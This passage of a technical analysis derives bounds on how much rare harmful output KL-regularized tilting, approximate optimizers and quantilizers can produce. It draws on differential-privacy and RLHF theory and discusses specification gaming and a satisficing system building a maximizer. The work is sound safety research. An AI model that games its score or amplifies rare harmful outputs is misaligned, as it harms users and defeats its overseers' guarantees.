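The exact maximum is lower still. The divergence is the base average of u log u, where u is the density ratio. For given highest and lowest ratios, u log u lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends, because it is convex. The divergence is therefore largest when every output has one of the two extreme ratios, meaning that the objective gives only its top score or its bottom score. Let w be the base probability of the top scorers. Setting the bottom score to 0, Z is 1 + w(exp(s) − 1), and the divergence is s w exp(s)/Z − log Z. Maximizing over w gives Z = s exp(s)/(exp(s) − 1), and the largest divergence is

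s/(exp(s) − 1) − 1 − log(s/(exp(s) − 1))

Dong and colleagues derive this expression. In *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Harrison and Manurangsi (2025) confirm that a pair of two-outcome distributions attains it, and add that s²/8 is tight only as s approaches zero.

| Range over temperature s | exp(s) | s²/8 (nats) | Exact maximum KL (nats) | Highest harm at p = 0.000001 |
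|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 148 | 3.1 | 2.42 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 12.5 | 6.70 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 28.1 | 11.29 | 77% |

For large s, the exact maximum is close to s − 1 − log s, so the upper bound s²/8 is loose. Above s = 8 it exceeds the simpler bound s, which holds because the average log density ratio can't exceed the largest one.

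The last two columns describe different objectives. To reach the maximum KL, the objective has to give its top score to about a third of the base's outputs at s = 1, and to about 0.04% of them at s = 10. Harm is highest when the objective rewards only the harmful outputs. At s = 10, that objective produces a KL of about 0.19 nats, compared with the maximum of 6.70.

The guarantee's strength depends mainly on how s compares with log(1/p), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million harm. To keep such a harm within ten times its base rate under any objective, s must be at most 2.3. When s reaches 13.8, the worst-case probability of the harm is 50%, and from there on the bound gives little protection unless the exact cap, computed from Z, is much smaller than exp(s).

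## Does the protection come from the tilting or from the limit on range over temperature?

The protection comes from the limit on s, the objective's range divided by the temperature. Exact tilting turns a limit on the objective into a limit on the density ratios, but without a known limit on s, an exact tilt can do as much harm as any other distribution with the same KL divergence.

### The two guarantees at equal KL

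Fix s, and set the KL budget to the largest divergence that an exact tilt with that s can spend. Every such tilt then lies inside the KL ball, so the ball's worst case can't be lower than the tilt's. For a one-in-a-million harm, the difference is large at small s and almost disappears at large s:

| s | Largest KL of a tilt (nats) | Most harm from any tilt with this s | Most harm from a tilt that spends all of this KL | Most harm in the KL ball |
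|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.123 | 2.7 in a million | 1.7 in a million | 1.4% |
| 5 | 2.42 | 0.015% | 0.0029% | 21% |
| 10 | 6.70 | 2.2% | 0.22% | 53% |
| 15 | 11.29 | 77% | 22% | 85% |

The ball's worst case is about 5,300 times the tilt's at s = 1, 1,400 times at s = 5, 25 times at s = 10, and 1.1 times at s = 15.

The third and fourth columns differ because the objective that rewards only harm produces little KL divergence. At s = 10, a tilt that uses the full 6.70 nats raises the top-scoring 0.04% of the base's outputs to 90% of the probability. Each of these outputs becomes (exp(s) − 1)/s times as likely, about 2,200 times here, so a one-in-a-million harm among them reaches a probability of 0.22%. An arbitrary distribution with the same KL divergence can favor only the harmful outputs, which raises the probability of harm to 53%.

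The comparison looks this lopsided only because the harm is rare. With s = 5 and a harm that the base produces 1% of the time, the limits are 60% for the tilt and 66% for the ball. At a base rate of 2.7%, both limits are 81%, because the objective that rewards only the harm then also uses the most KL.

### Every distribution is a tilt of something

Take any distribution Q that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the base. Pick any temperature T and define an objective by

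r(x) = T log(Q(x)/P(x))

Any distribution Q with the same support as P is the exact tilted optimum for the objective r(x) = T log(Q(x)/P(x)), because P(x) exp(r(x)/T) then equals Q(x), which already sums to 1. On a finite list of outputs this objective is bounded, so knowing that Q is the tilted optimum of some bounded objective rules out almost nothing. The protection depends on the range of r/T, which in this construction is the gap between the highest and lowest values of log(Q(x)/P(x)).

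The worst distribution in a KL ball is itself an exact exponential tilt of a bounded objective, one that scores 1 on harm and 0 on everything else. With a budget of 0.125 nats and a baseline harm probability of one in a million, this distribution multiplies the odds of a harmful output against a harmless one by about 14,760, or exp(9.6), which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.104. The bound based on s, the range over temperature, still holds, but at s = 9.6 it allows a harm probability of 1.45%, the same as the KL budget alone allows.

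A limit on s also gives no protection if the distribution isn't the tilted optimum. In the three-output example, s was only 1, but the distribution in the table's last row still raised the harm about 9,000-fold. The tight guarantee requires both an exact tilt and a known limit on s.

### What a fixed KL target does to the temperature

Suppose a developer chooses a KL target k instead of a temperature, and adjusts T until the tilted optimum has exactly that divergence from the base. As T falls, the divergence rises continuously from zero towards log(1/P(top)), where P(top) is the base probability of the top-scoring outputs, so each target below that limit corresponds to exactly one temperature. Watson and Holmes describe the strength of the tilt and the size of the KL ball as interchangeable. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013), which studies how much a financial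 portfolio could lose if its probability model is wrong, shows that this holds only below the limit. Once the budget reaches log(1/P(top)), the best choice is the base restricted to the top scorers, and a larger budget doesn't change it.

If the objective is unknown and can be any bounded function, exact tilting to a KL target gives no better worst-case guarantee than the KL ball itself. No distribution with divergence k can do more harm than the worst one in the ball, and an objective that rewards only harm produces exactly that distribution when its temperature is set to meet the target. The same holds for any bounded cost, because the worst distribution for a cost is the tilt by that cost.

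The units of the objective show why no better guarantee is possible. If we multiply every score by 100, the temperature that meets the target also rises 100-fold, and the resulting distribution is the same. Under a KL target, then, the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1 carries no information about s. The value of s depends instead on how rare high scores are under the base. The table takes a pass-or-fail objective (1 or 0) and a target of 0.125 nats:

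| Share of base outputs that pass | Temperature that meets the target | s | Times likelier each passing output becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.43 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 271 |
| 1 in a million | 0.10 | 9.6 | 14,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.063 | 15.9 | 8.4 million |

A developer who monitors only the KL divergence sees 0.125 nats in every row. If the temperature were instead fixed at 0.43, passing outputs could never become more than ten times likelier, and if only one output in a million passed, the KL divergence would be only 0.000014 nats. A developer with a target of 0.125 nats would treat the difference as unused budget and keep lowering the temperature until those rare passing outputs were 14,500 times likelier.

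This search for a temperature is the same calculation as the search for the ball's worst case. The earlier formula for the worst-case cost, with the objective in place of the cost, minimizes

F(T) = T log E_P[exp(r/T)] + T k

over T. Its slope is k − KL(Q_T‖P), where Q_T is the tilt at temperature T, and *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same result in terms of 1/T. Raising the temperature when the divergence is above target and lowering it when it is below therefore amounts to walking downhill on F. The minimum of F is the highest average score in the ball. If the objective happens to reward harm, it is the most harm in the ball.

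*GAV* (Li and Mou, 2026) uses the equivalence to test programs that solve differential equations on the problems where those programs do worst, without moving far from a realistic distribution of problems. It tilts that distribution by the program's error and calibrates the strength of the tilt to a chosen KL radius, which gives the worst distribution within that radius. But its proof that repeated testing and revision improves the program also assumes an upper limit on the strength of the tilt, which the KL radius does not supply.

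### Fixing the temperature or fixing the KL

Developers have good practical reasons to prefer a KL target to a fixed penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty constant when training models to summarize text, but adjusted it towards a KL target when training them to continue stories in a particular style. They used the target because runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. *Trust-PCL* (2017), a method for training robots and other controllers, searches for the penalty that brings the tilted optimum close to a chosen divergence, because the right penalty changes during training as the scores improve. According to *SPO* (2024), a KL limit is also less sensitive to the scale of the reward.

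That insensitivity makes tuning convenient, but it discards information the tighter guarantee depends on. The objective's scale determines s when the temperature is fixed, whereas a KL target allows any s that meets it.

A controller can combine the two designs by adjusting the temperature towards a KL target but never letting it fall below a floor. If the objective has a range of 1 and the floor is 0.2, then s is at most 5 and a one-in-a-million harm stays below 0.015%, whatever the target. Some published controllers already have a floor, but it protects only if it is high enough. The controller in *Pixelis* (2026) allows the penalty to fall to 0.001. With an objective of range 1, that temperature would put s at 1,000, and the bound would not rule out harm with probability 1.

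A KL target also has to measure divergence from the trusted base to limit harm relative to it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the training method that Ziegler and colleagues used, describes an adaptive penalty that sets a KL target for each update and measures divergence from the model just before that update. Many small updates can together move the model far from the base.

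A fixed temperature gives a guarantee only if the range of the objective is known. A grader that marks on a fixed scale has a known range. A learned reward model may have no such limit, and its scores on base samples don't establish one. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs from the base model. This keeps the scale consistent between runs, but it doesn't limit the range. An output with a base probability of one in a million could score 1,000 and add only about 1 to the variance. At a temperature of 0.1, s would then be at least 10,000. Clipping scores to a fixed interval before training would limit the range, but it would remove any differences between scores beyond the same end of the interval.

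### When each bound is tighter

If we know both the KL divergence of an exact tilt and a limit on s, both bounds hold and we can use the smaller one. To find where they cross, let q be the ball's worst case for a budget of k nats. The bound based on s gives the same q when

s = log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))

Below this value the limit on s gives the tighter guarantee, and above it the KL divergence does. For a one-in-a-million harm:

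| KL divergence (nats) | Ball's worst case | The limit on s is tighter when s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.4 |
| 0.125 | 1.45% | 9.6 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 11.6 |
| 6.70 | 53% | 14.0 |

For rare harms, the tilt allows a harm probability of about p exp(s), and the KL ball allows about k/log(1/p). These are equal when s is about log(1/p) − log(log(1/p)/k). At k = 0.125 nats this gives 9.1, which is below the exact 9.6 because k/log(1/p) underestimates the ball's worst case.

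The crossing point rises as the harm becomes rarer. At 0.125 nats, it is 9.6 for a one-in-a-million harm and 15.9 for a one-in-a-billion harm. For a fixed s and a fixed KL divergence, the limit on s therefore gives the tighter bound once the harm is rare enough, because that bound falls in proportion to p, while the KL ball's worst case falls only roughly as 1/log(1/p).

The KL bound is still useful when s is large or unknown and selection has barely changed the distribution. If a developer uses a learned reward of unknown range and measures a divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit on s gives no guarantee, but the KL bound still keeps harm at or below 0.16%. At s = 10, the KL bound is tighter when the divergence is below 0.19 nats. Without further information about the objective, no guarantee can beat the smaller of the two bounds, because an objective that rewards only harm can attain it. It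 does so when s equals the smaller of its limit and the value that uses up the KL budget.

### When harmless outputs share the top score

More knowledge about the objective can give a much tighter limit, even with a KL target. Suppose that harmless outputs with the highest possible score have a total base probability of m. Before normalization, the tilt gives these outputs a combined weight of m exp(max r/T). The harmful outputs can't score higher, so their combined weight is at most p exp(max r/T). Dividing the second weight by the first removes the temperature:

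Q*(H)/(1 − Q*(H)) ≤ p/m

With m at 1% and p at one in a million, the odds of harm are at most 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, at every temperature. The odds nearly reach this limit when the harmful outputs also have the top score and the temperature approaches zero. The tilt then keeps only the top-scoring outputs, which uses 4.6 nats of KL. An arbitrary distribution with the same KL could produce harm 38% of the time.

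If the remaining 99% of outputs score 0, that harmful distribution has an average score of about 0.39, compared with 1 for the tilt. An exact optimizer would never choose it. The harmless top scorers are 10,000 times more common than the harmful outputs, so moving the same amount of probability to the harmless ones uses far less KL and raises the average score just as much.

Setting a KL target doesn't remove this protection, because the limit holds at every temperature. With a target of 0.125 nats, the harm rises to at most 9.2 in a million. If only the 1% and the harmful outputs have the top score, this objective can't reach a target of 6 nats. However far the developer lowered the temperature, the KL would not exceed 4.6 nats, and harm would stay at or below 0.01%.

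The argument requires knowing that harmless outputs with the top score are common and that no harmful output scores higher. It doesn't use s or the lowest score. Base samples can support the first claim, since a thousand would contain about ten such outputs, and people could check whether they are harmless. Samples can't establish the second claim when harm is rare, so the form of the objective has to guarantee it. A pass-or-fail test does this, as does a ceiling on the score that a fair share of harmless outputs reach.

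Without such a ceiling, a fine-grained score may be slightly higher for some harmful outputs than for any harmless one. If the gap is at most g points, the odds of harm are at most (p/m) exp(g/T), so the limit again depends on the temperature. With a gap of half a point, harm can reach 1.5% at T = 0.1 and 69% at T = 0.05.

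## How much of the guarantee survives approximate optimization?

Very little of the guarantee survives if an analyst knows only that the penalized objective came close to its maximum. At s = 1, the exact tilted optimum keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million harm at or below 2.7 in a million. A distribution that falls short of the maximum by only a hundredth of the temperature can produce that harm 0.18% of the time, about 670 times as often. Other kinds of error weaken the guarantee far less, so how much survives depends on the kind of error as well as its size.

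### A small shortfall leaves a KL ball around the optimum

The shortfall of a distribution Q is the best attainable value of the penalized objective minus J(Q). By the identity behind the tilted optimum, a shortfall of d means exactly that

KL(Q‖Q*) = d/T

A near-optimal distribution therefore lies in a small KL ball around Q*, and the shortfall alone does not rule out any other distribution in that ball. The worst case comes from the same equation as for a ball around the base, with the harm rate of Q* replacing p. The table shows the results for a one-in-a-million harm at s = 1.

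| Shortfall | Most harm allowed | Times the exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 in a million | 1 |
| 0.000001 T | 5.4 in a million | 2 |
| 0.0001 T | 51 in a million | 19 |
| 0.001 T | 0.028% | 101 |
| 0.01 T | 0.18% | 670 |
| 0.1 T | 1.3% | 4,900 |

Multiplying a small harm probability h by u takes about h(u log u − u + 1) nats. Doubling it takes 0.39h, which is about one millionth of a nat here. To guarantee that the probability no more than doubles, an optimizer would have to come within about a millionth of T of the maximum. The required accuracy, as a fraction of T, is of the same order as the base harm rate, so for a one-in-a-billion harm it would be about a billionth.

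For heavy-tailed costs such as the power law, none of the guarantee survives. Q* has the same kind of tail as the base because its density ratios are bounded, so any KL ball around Q* again contains distributions with infinite average cost.

### Why training barely registers the harm

In the three-output example at T = 1, the offending distribution is a mixture. It draws from Q* about 99.8% of the time and produces the harmful output the rest of the time. The mixture's shortfall is 0.01, its harm rate is 0.18%, and it looks like this beside the exact optimum:

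| | Average score | KL from base (nats) | Penalized objective | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum Q* | 0.2320 | 0.0734 | 0.1586 | 2.3 in a million |
| Mixture | 0.2333 | 0.0848 | 0.1486 | 0.18% |

The mixture has a slightly higher average score because the harmful output has the top score. The only indication of a problem is an extra 0.011 nats of divergence.

That sign is also hard to see in samples. For each output, define the penalized score

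v(x) = r(x) − T log(Q(x)/P(x))

whose average under Q is J(Q). At the exact optimum, v(x) equals T log Z for every output. Under the mixture, every harmless output has a v slightly above that value, by 0.0018, and the harmful output has a v that is 6.6 below it. A batch of 128 outputs contains no harmful one about 80% of the time, and the estimate from such a batch is then higher than the true maximum.

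A language model's developers can compute the penalized score v(x) for any answer they sample, since both models assign it a probability. An answer whose v is far below the others has become much more likely than the tilt allows, and developers can detect this without recognizing the answer as harmful. But they have to sample it first, and at a harm rate of 5 in a million, a harmful answer appears on average once in 200,000 samples.

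Gradient training has the same difficulty. Suppose that a model stores one adjustable number for each output and turns these numbers into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating and normalizing. The gradient of J with respect to the number for x is

Q(x) × (v(x) − J(Q))

When harm occurs at twice its optimal rate, the bracket is about −0.69T, but Q(x) is only about 5 in a million, so the correcting force is about 3 millionths of T. The force shrinks in proportion to Q(x), the probability it is meant to reduce.

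An experiment with a small language model shows the effect. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained DistilGPT2 to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier's output as the reward. Because the answers were so short, they could calculate exactly the total probability of outputs containing words from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. Their own method, which trains a second model to find low-reward outputs and then makes those outputs less likely, reduced it much further. All methods achieved nearly the same average reward, so average reward did not distinguish a model that had nearly eliminated the bad outputs from one that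 had not, even though the reward here penalized them. Their method also takes more computation per update because it needs a second set of samples.

### A shortfall averaged over prompts

Training theory usually averages the shortfall over many prompts. For example, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies training on users' corrections to a model's drafts, and defines both the shortfall and the distance between two models as averages over contexts.

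If the average shortfall is 0.01T, the average harm rate is still at most 0.18%, because worst-case harm is a concave function of the shortfall and is therefore highest on average when the shortfall is spread evenly. The limits for individual prompts are much weaker. If the whole shortfall falls on 1% of prompts, it is T on each of them, and the harm rate on those prompts can reach 10%. If it falls on one prompt in a thousand, the rate on those prompts can reach 82%. With the same average shortfall, about one prompt in 1,280 could get a harmful answer every time while the model answered all the others with the exact tilt. A user who keeps asking one kind of question could then get only harmful answers.

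### What each kind of error preserves

An optimizer can be close to Q* in several senses, and some of these senses protect against rare harm much better than others. The table uses s = 1 and a one-in-a-million harm, with an error of 0.01 in each of the first four rows after the optimum.

| What an analyst knows about Q | Most harm allowed |
|---|---|
| It is the exact optimum | 2.72 in a million |
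| KL(Q‖Q*) is 0.01 nats (a shortfall of 0.01T) | 0.18% |
| KL(Q*‖Q), the divergence in the other direction, is 0.01 nats | 1.0% |
| Total variation distance from Q* is 0.01 | 1.0% |
| No log probability differs from that of Q* by more than 0.01 | 2.75 in a million |
| It is the exact tilt of a wrong score whose range is at most T | 2.72 in a million |
| It is a mixture of Q* and the base | 2.72 in a million |

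Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A distance of ξ can therefore add up to ξ to the harm probability, whatever it was before, so ξ has to be about one in a million to be harmless here. The other measures can also be large when total variation distance is small. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2022) describes a distribution that is almost uniform but concentrates a small probability δ on an interval of length δ exp(−1/δ). With δ = 0.01, its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 0.01, and its KL divergence is 0.99 nats. If Q* were uniform, the shortfall would be almost T.

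By contrast, a bound on the largest error in log probability limits harm by a multiplicative factor. If log Q(x) is within e of log Q*(x) for every output, then Q(H) is at most exp(e) times Q*(H), and the density-ratio cap rises only from exp(s) to exp(s + e). An error of 0.7 therefore at most roughly doubles the probability of harm, however rare the harm is. The logarithm of Q(x)/Q*(x) also lies in an interval of width 2e, so the earlier bound of one eighth of the squared width gives a shortfall of at most Te²/2. But a tiny shortfall doesn't guarantee a small error in log probability, which can still be 6.6 on one rare output.

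Exactly optimizing a wrong score preserves the cap, because the cap depends on the score's range, not its accuracy. Mixing Q* with the base also preserves it, because the mixture's density ratio lies between that of Q* and 1. So does stopping an optimizer on the way from the base to Q*, if it has passed only through weaker tilts. The base itself raises no output's probability, yet its shortfall can be up to T/8 at s = 1, more than twelve times the 0.01T in the example. A choice with a large shortfall may therefore be safer than one with a tiny shortfall, because the shortfall measures distance from the optimum but not direction.

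### How privacy researchers repair approximate samplers

Differential privacy researchers have faced this problem for years, because they usually cannot sample exactly from the exponential mechanism. When the possible outputs are, say, all settings of a statistical model, they cannot compute the normalizing constant. Instead they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts at some output, proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them by a rule that moves the distribution towards the target as the number of steps grows. After any finite number of steps, the distribution is only approximately right.

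The exact mechanism gives pure privacy, a strict limit of exp(ε) on every probability ratio. With an approximate sampler that is within total variation distance ξ of its target, a probability may exceed this limit by an additional amount

δ = (1 + exp(ε)) ξ

Moving from the approximate distribution to the exact one adds ξ, the exact guarantee multiplies by exp(ε), and moving back to an approximate distribution on the neighbouring dataset adds another ξ, multiplied by exp(ε). For harm relative to a base, only one distribution is approximate, so the added term is just ξ. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy*, warn that δ limits how often a breach occurs but not how severe it is.

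Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, prove the result for a chain stopped after n steps, with δ shrinking as the chain converges. They also prove, conversely, that if the stopped chain has a privacy guarantee its target lacks, the two must be at least a certain distance apart in total variation. So if the target lacks the guarantee, a sufficiently accurate sampler will lack it too. Likewise, in selection, an accurate optimizer of an objective that rewards harm will produce nearly as much harm as the exact tilt.

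Researchers have restored the pure guarantee in three ways, each at a cost.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi directly control the largest log-probability error, which privacy researchers call the infinity distance. They assume that the target is log-concave (its log density is a concave function), that its score changes at a limited rate, and that the outputs fill a bounded convex region. To convert a sample that is accurate in total variation, they move it to a random point in a small surrounding ball, stretch the result slightly outward, and keep it with probability one half if it is still inside the region. Otherwise they start again with a fresh sample.

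The random move flattens any narrow spike by spreading its probability over the volume of the ball, which is tiny in high dimensions. For example, if the target is uniform on a region of volume 1 in ten dimensions and the ball has radius 0.01, the ball's volume is about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰. A spike must then have probability below about 2.6 × 10⁻²¹ to raise the density by no more than 10%. The theorem therefore requires a total variation error that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is feasible because some chains converge exponentially fast. For regions with flat faces, the number of score evaluations grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas the number of steps in an earlier method grew with 1/ε² and the tenth power of the dimension.

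Lin and colleagues add noise to hide the sampler's error, which they measure by the Wasserstein-infinity distance. This is the smallest distance Δ for which samples from the two distributions can be paired so that no pair is further apart than Δ. The approximate sample is then an exact sample plus an error of at most Δ, so they scale the noise to Δ. To convert a total variation bound into a bound on this distance, they too need the total variation error to be exponentially small in the dimension, along with a lower bound on the target's density. For strongly convex, smooth losses, their algorithm achieves the best possible accuracy under pure privacy in time nearly linear in the size of the dataset.

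Both repairs rely on outputs being points in space, where a small random shift does little damage. Text has no equivalent of such a shift, so neither repair carries over directly to language models.

The third repair removes the error instead of hiding it. In *Exact Privacy Guarantees for Markov Chain Implementations of the Exponential Mechanism*, Seeman, Reimherr and Slavković (2022) add one artificial output to the target and give it a share k of the probability. Each time the chain returns to this output, it restarts independently of its past, and an algorithm can use these returns to construct an exact draw in a finite, random number of steps. The expected number of proposals is at most 48/(k²(1 − k)²a), where a is the chain's lowest probability of accepting its next proposal from any current output. Even at the best choice, k = 0.5, this bound is 768/a, though Seeman and colleagues consider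 it very loose. The method needs a bounded set of outputs. Lin and colleagues object that in the worst case the acceptance rate can be exponentially low and the running time exponentially long.

### Training theory that controls the log-probability error

Some theory of reinforcement learning does bound the largest log-probability error, for problems small enough to give each output its own entry in a table. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, study an update that corrects the gradient for the current probabilities and so removes the factor Q(x) that slows ordinary gradient training on rare outputs. They regularize with entropy, which corresponds to a KL penalty with a uniform base, and another base only adds T log P(x) to the score. For a single decision with step size h, the update then amounts to

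Q_new(x) ∝ Q(x)^(1 − hT) × Q*(x)^(hT)

Each step replaces Q with a weighted geometric average of itself and the optimum. Cen and colleagues prove that after n steps the largest log-probability error is at most 2(1 − hT)ⁿ times its starting value. If hT = 0.1 and Q starts at the base, where the error is at most s = 1, the bound after 50 steps is about 0.01.

If this update starts from the base, the harm guarantee holds even before it converges. After n steps, Q is the exact tilt of the base with strength (1 − (1 − hT)ⁿ)/T instead of 1/T. At hT = 0.1, ten steps reach 65% of the final strength, which gives a cap of exp(0.65s). Stopping early therefore leaves a sizeable shortfall but gives a better harm guarantee than the optimum.

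The result extends to sequences of decisions, with the same geometric rate and a constant that depends on the starting errors in values and log probabilities. The number of updates needed grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required and hardly depends on the number of states or actions. If the learner has only estimates of the values, the error still falls geometrically until it reaches a floor proportional to the largest error of any estimate. For a single decision, if the score is never wrong by more than g points, the log-probability error is at most 2g/T in the limit. To keep harm within 10% of its optimal rate, the score has to be accurate to about T/20 on every output, including outputs nobody has sampled.

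Ordinary gradient training has a weaker guarantee. Cen and colleagues quote an earlier theorem by Mei and others, in which the bound on the shortfall shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of the lowest probability the model gives any action during training. If that probability is one in a million, its square is 10⁻¹². This bound alone doesn't prove that learning is slow, but they also cite examples in which ordinary gradient methods without regularization take exponentially long.

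A language model cannot store a separate entry for each answer, so its updates affect many answers at once. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves fast convergence for one simple model of this kind, up to an error that depends on how well the model can represent the values. According to *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025), the shortfall at high temperature depends on the average squared error of the estimated advantages (how much better each action is than the current average). This average can be small even when the error on a rare output is large. If a score is wrong only on a single one-in-a-million output, where it is 3T too high, its root-mean-square error under the base is only 0.003T, but tilting by that score makes the output about 20 times likelier than it should be.

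### Training theory that controls only the shortfall

Much of the recent theory of KL-regularized learning measures success by the shortfall alone. The standard setting is a bandit, where a learner makes one choice per round and estimates the rewards from noisy observations. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* shows that the number of samples needed to reach a small shortfall e grows as 1/e with KL regularization and as 1/e² without it. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), the learner's regret is the sum of its shortfalls over all rounds.

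These rates help less when the aim is to limit rare harm. Guaranteeing from the shortfall that a one-in-a-million harm at most doubles requires e to be about a millionth of T. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for learning from a fixed dataset generated by the base distribution. The algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(Te), up to logarithms and a coefficient for how well the data cover the outputs that matter. At T = 1 that is at least on the order of a million samples, and a lower bound of the same form shows that no algorithm can do much better. Checking the base distribution for harm directly takes about as many samples.

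The coverage coefficient is computed from a ratio for each answer. The ratio divides two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement on that answer by their average squared disagreement under the base, using the pair of candidates that makes it largest. If two candidates differ only on a one-in-a-million answer, that answer's ratio is a million. *Sharp Analysis* uses the largest ratio over all answers, while Zhao, Ji and colleagues need only the average ratio under the tilted optimum Q*. The rare answer adds to that average a million times its probability under Q*, which is its density ratio and is at most 2.72 at s = 1. The average can therefore be small even though the data contain almost nothing about the answer.

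The algorithm is nevertheless much safer than its accuracy guarantee implies, because it returns an exact tilt of an estimated score. The score is a fitted reward between 0 and 1 minus a penalty, which is larger for rare answers that the data cover poorly. The penalty widens the range of scores, but because it only lowers them, the cap for a prompt is at most exp((1 + m)/T), where m is the average penalty under the base. In practice, the harm guarantee comes from the form of the output distribution, and the theorem about the shortfall adds almost nothing.

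*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds both kinds of error for the same algorithm. It considers sequences of decisions, where the shortfall equals T times a KL divergence between whole trajectories, with later steps discounted. The learner can sample the consequences of any action in any state any number of times, and then computes the exact optimum for the estimated problem. With N samples of each action, the largest error in the estimated values falls as 1/√N, while the shortfall eventually falls as 1/N.

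For rare harm, the slower rate is more useful. Ruling out more than a doubling at a single decision requires value errors below about 0.35T. Getting the same guarantee from the shortfall requires a shortfall below about a millionth of T, which takes around 100,000 times as many samples, ignoring constants. Liu's bounds do not depend on an action's base probability, because the learner samples rare actions as often as common ones. But this makes the total number of samples proportional to the number of state–action pairs, which is infeasible when each action is a complete answer in English. Over a sequence of decisions, the log-probability errors of the individual steps also add up.

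All three analyses that return an exact tilt assume that it can be computed exactly. *Sharp Analysis* assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that computes the tilted distribution exactly for any given reward, and suggests approximating it by sampling methods or by further rounds of training on preferences. The sample counts don't include the error from that approximation. With such an error, the guarantee must again allow for any distribution in a KL ball around the tilt, unless the procedure itself limits how much likelier any output can become.

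## Which selection rules keep the density ratio capped?

Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling, exact rejection sampling and tilting by rank all cap the density ratio by construction, so their guarantees don't depend on how close an optimizer came to its optimum. A check on each output can cap the density ratio of a model that is already trained.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer that samples from the top-scoring fraction f of the base has a cap of 1/f and a KL divergence of log(1/f). (If the cutoff falls in the middle of an output, that output gets only the share that fits, and the divergence is slightly lower.)

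Jessica Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest average score of any rule with the same guarantee on expected cost. The guarantee is that, for every cost c(x) ≥ 0, the expected cost under Q is at most M times the expected cost under the base P. Applying this to a cost that is 1 on a single output x and 0 on everything else shows that Q(x) can be at most M P(x). The highest average score under that limit comes from assigning outputs their maximum probability M P(x), in order from the highest score down, until the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen outputs then have a total base probability of 1/M, so the result is a quantilizer with f = 1/M. The tilted optimum has the highest average score when the limit is on KL divergence instead.

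The theorem also helps a developer choose f. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes an output's true performance as its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k under the base, a quantilizer's true performance averages at least its mean score minus k/f. Suppose scores range evenly from 0 to 100 under the base and k is half a point. Sampling from the top 10% then guarantees an average true performance of at least 95 − 5 = 90. Sampling from the top 1% guarantees only 99.5 − 50 = 49.5, which is the base's average true performance without any selection.

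### When the hidden part can also be good

Taylor's theorem assumes that the hidden part only does damage. If it can also do good, a quantilizer may discard the outputs that have the benefit. Carey extends the theorem to hidden benefits of up to c points and finds that the quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the guarantee drops by a further c(1 − f)/f. At f = 0.1, each point of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by nine points.

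The result changes if hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit doesn't. Carey proves that the best guarantee then comes either from the single highest-scoring output or from the unmodified base. A quantilizer may discard every output with a hidden benefit, and everything it keeps could carry the maximum hidden harm. The top-scoring output has the same worst case and a higher score.

If the hidden part is unbounded in both directions, only the base has a guarantee. Any other distribution, including the tilted optimum, makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. A huge cost on an output that became more likely and a matching benefit on one that became less likely can cancel out under the base, and the selected distribution then does arbitrarily badly. The earlier bound for costs of either sign avoids this problem because it uses the base average of |c|, where costs and benefits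 can't cancel.

MIRI lists a related weakness: quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the base does 1,000 points of harm and 1,000 points of good on average, a 0.1-quantilizer could do 10,000 points of harm and no good. A cap on the density ratio does limit the risk, raised about systems that aim only for a good enough result, that the system might build a maximizer to get it. If the base rarely hands its task to a maximizer, an f-quantilizer will do so at most 1/f times as often.

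Carey also warns about rules that look similar to these but don't cap the density ratio. A system might score each action, add a weighted bonus for resembling the demonstrations, and then take the action with the highest total. The objective resembles KL regularization, but the system puts all its probability on one action. If that action had a base probability of 10⁻³⁰, it has become 10³⁰ times as likely.

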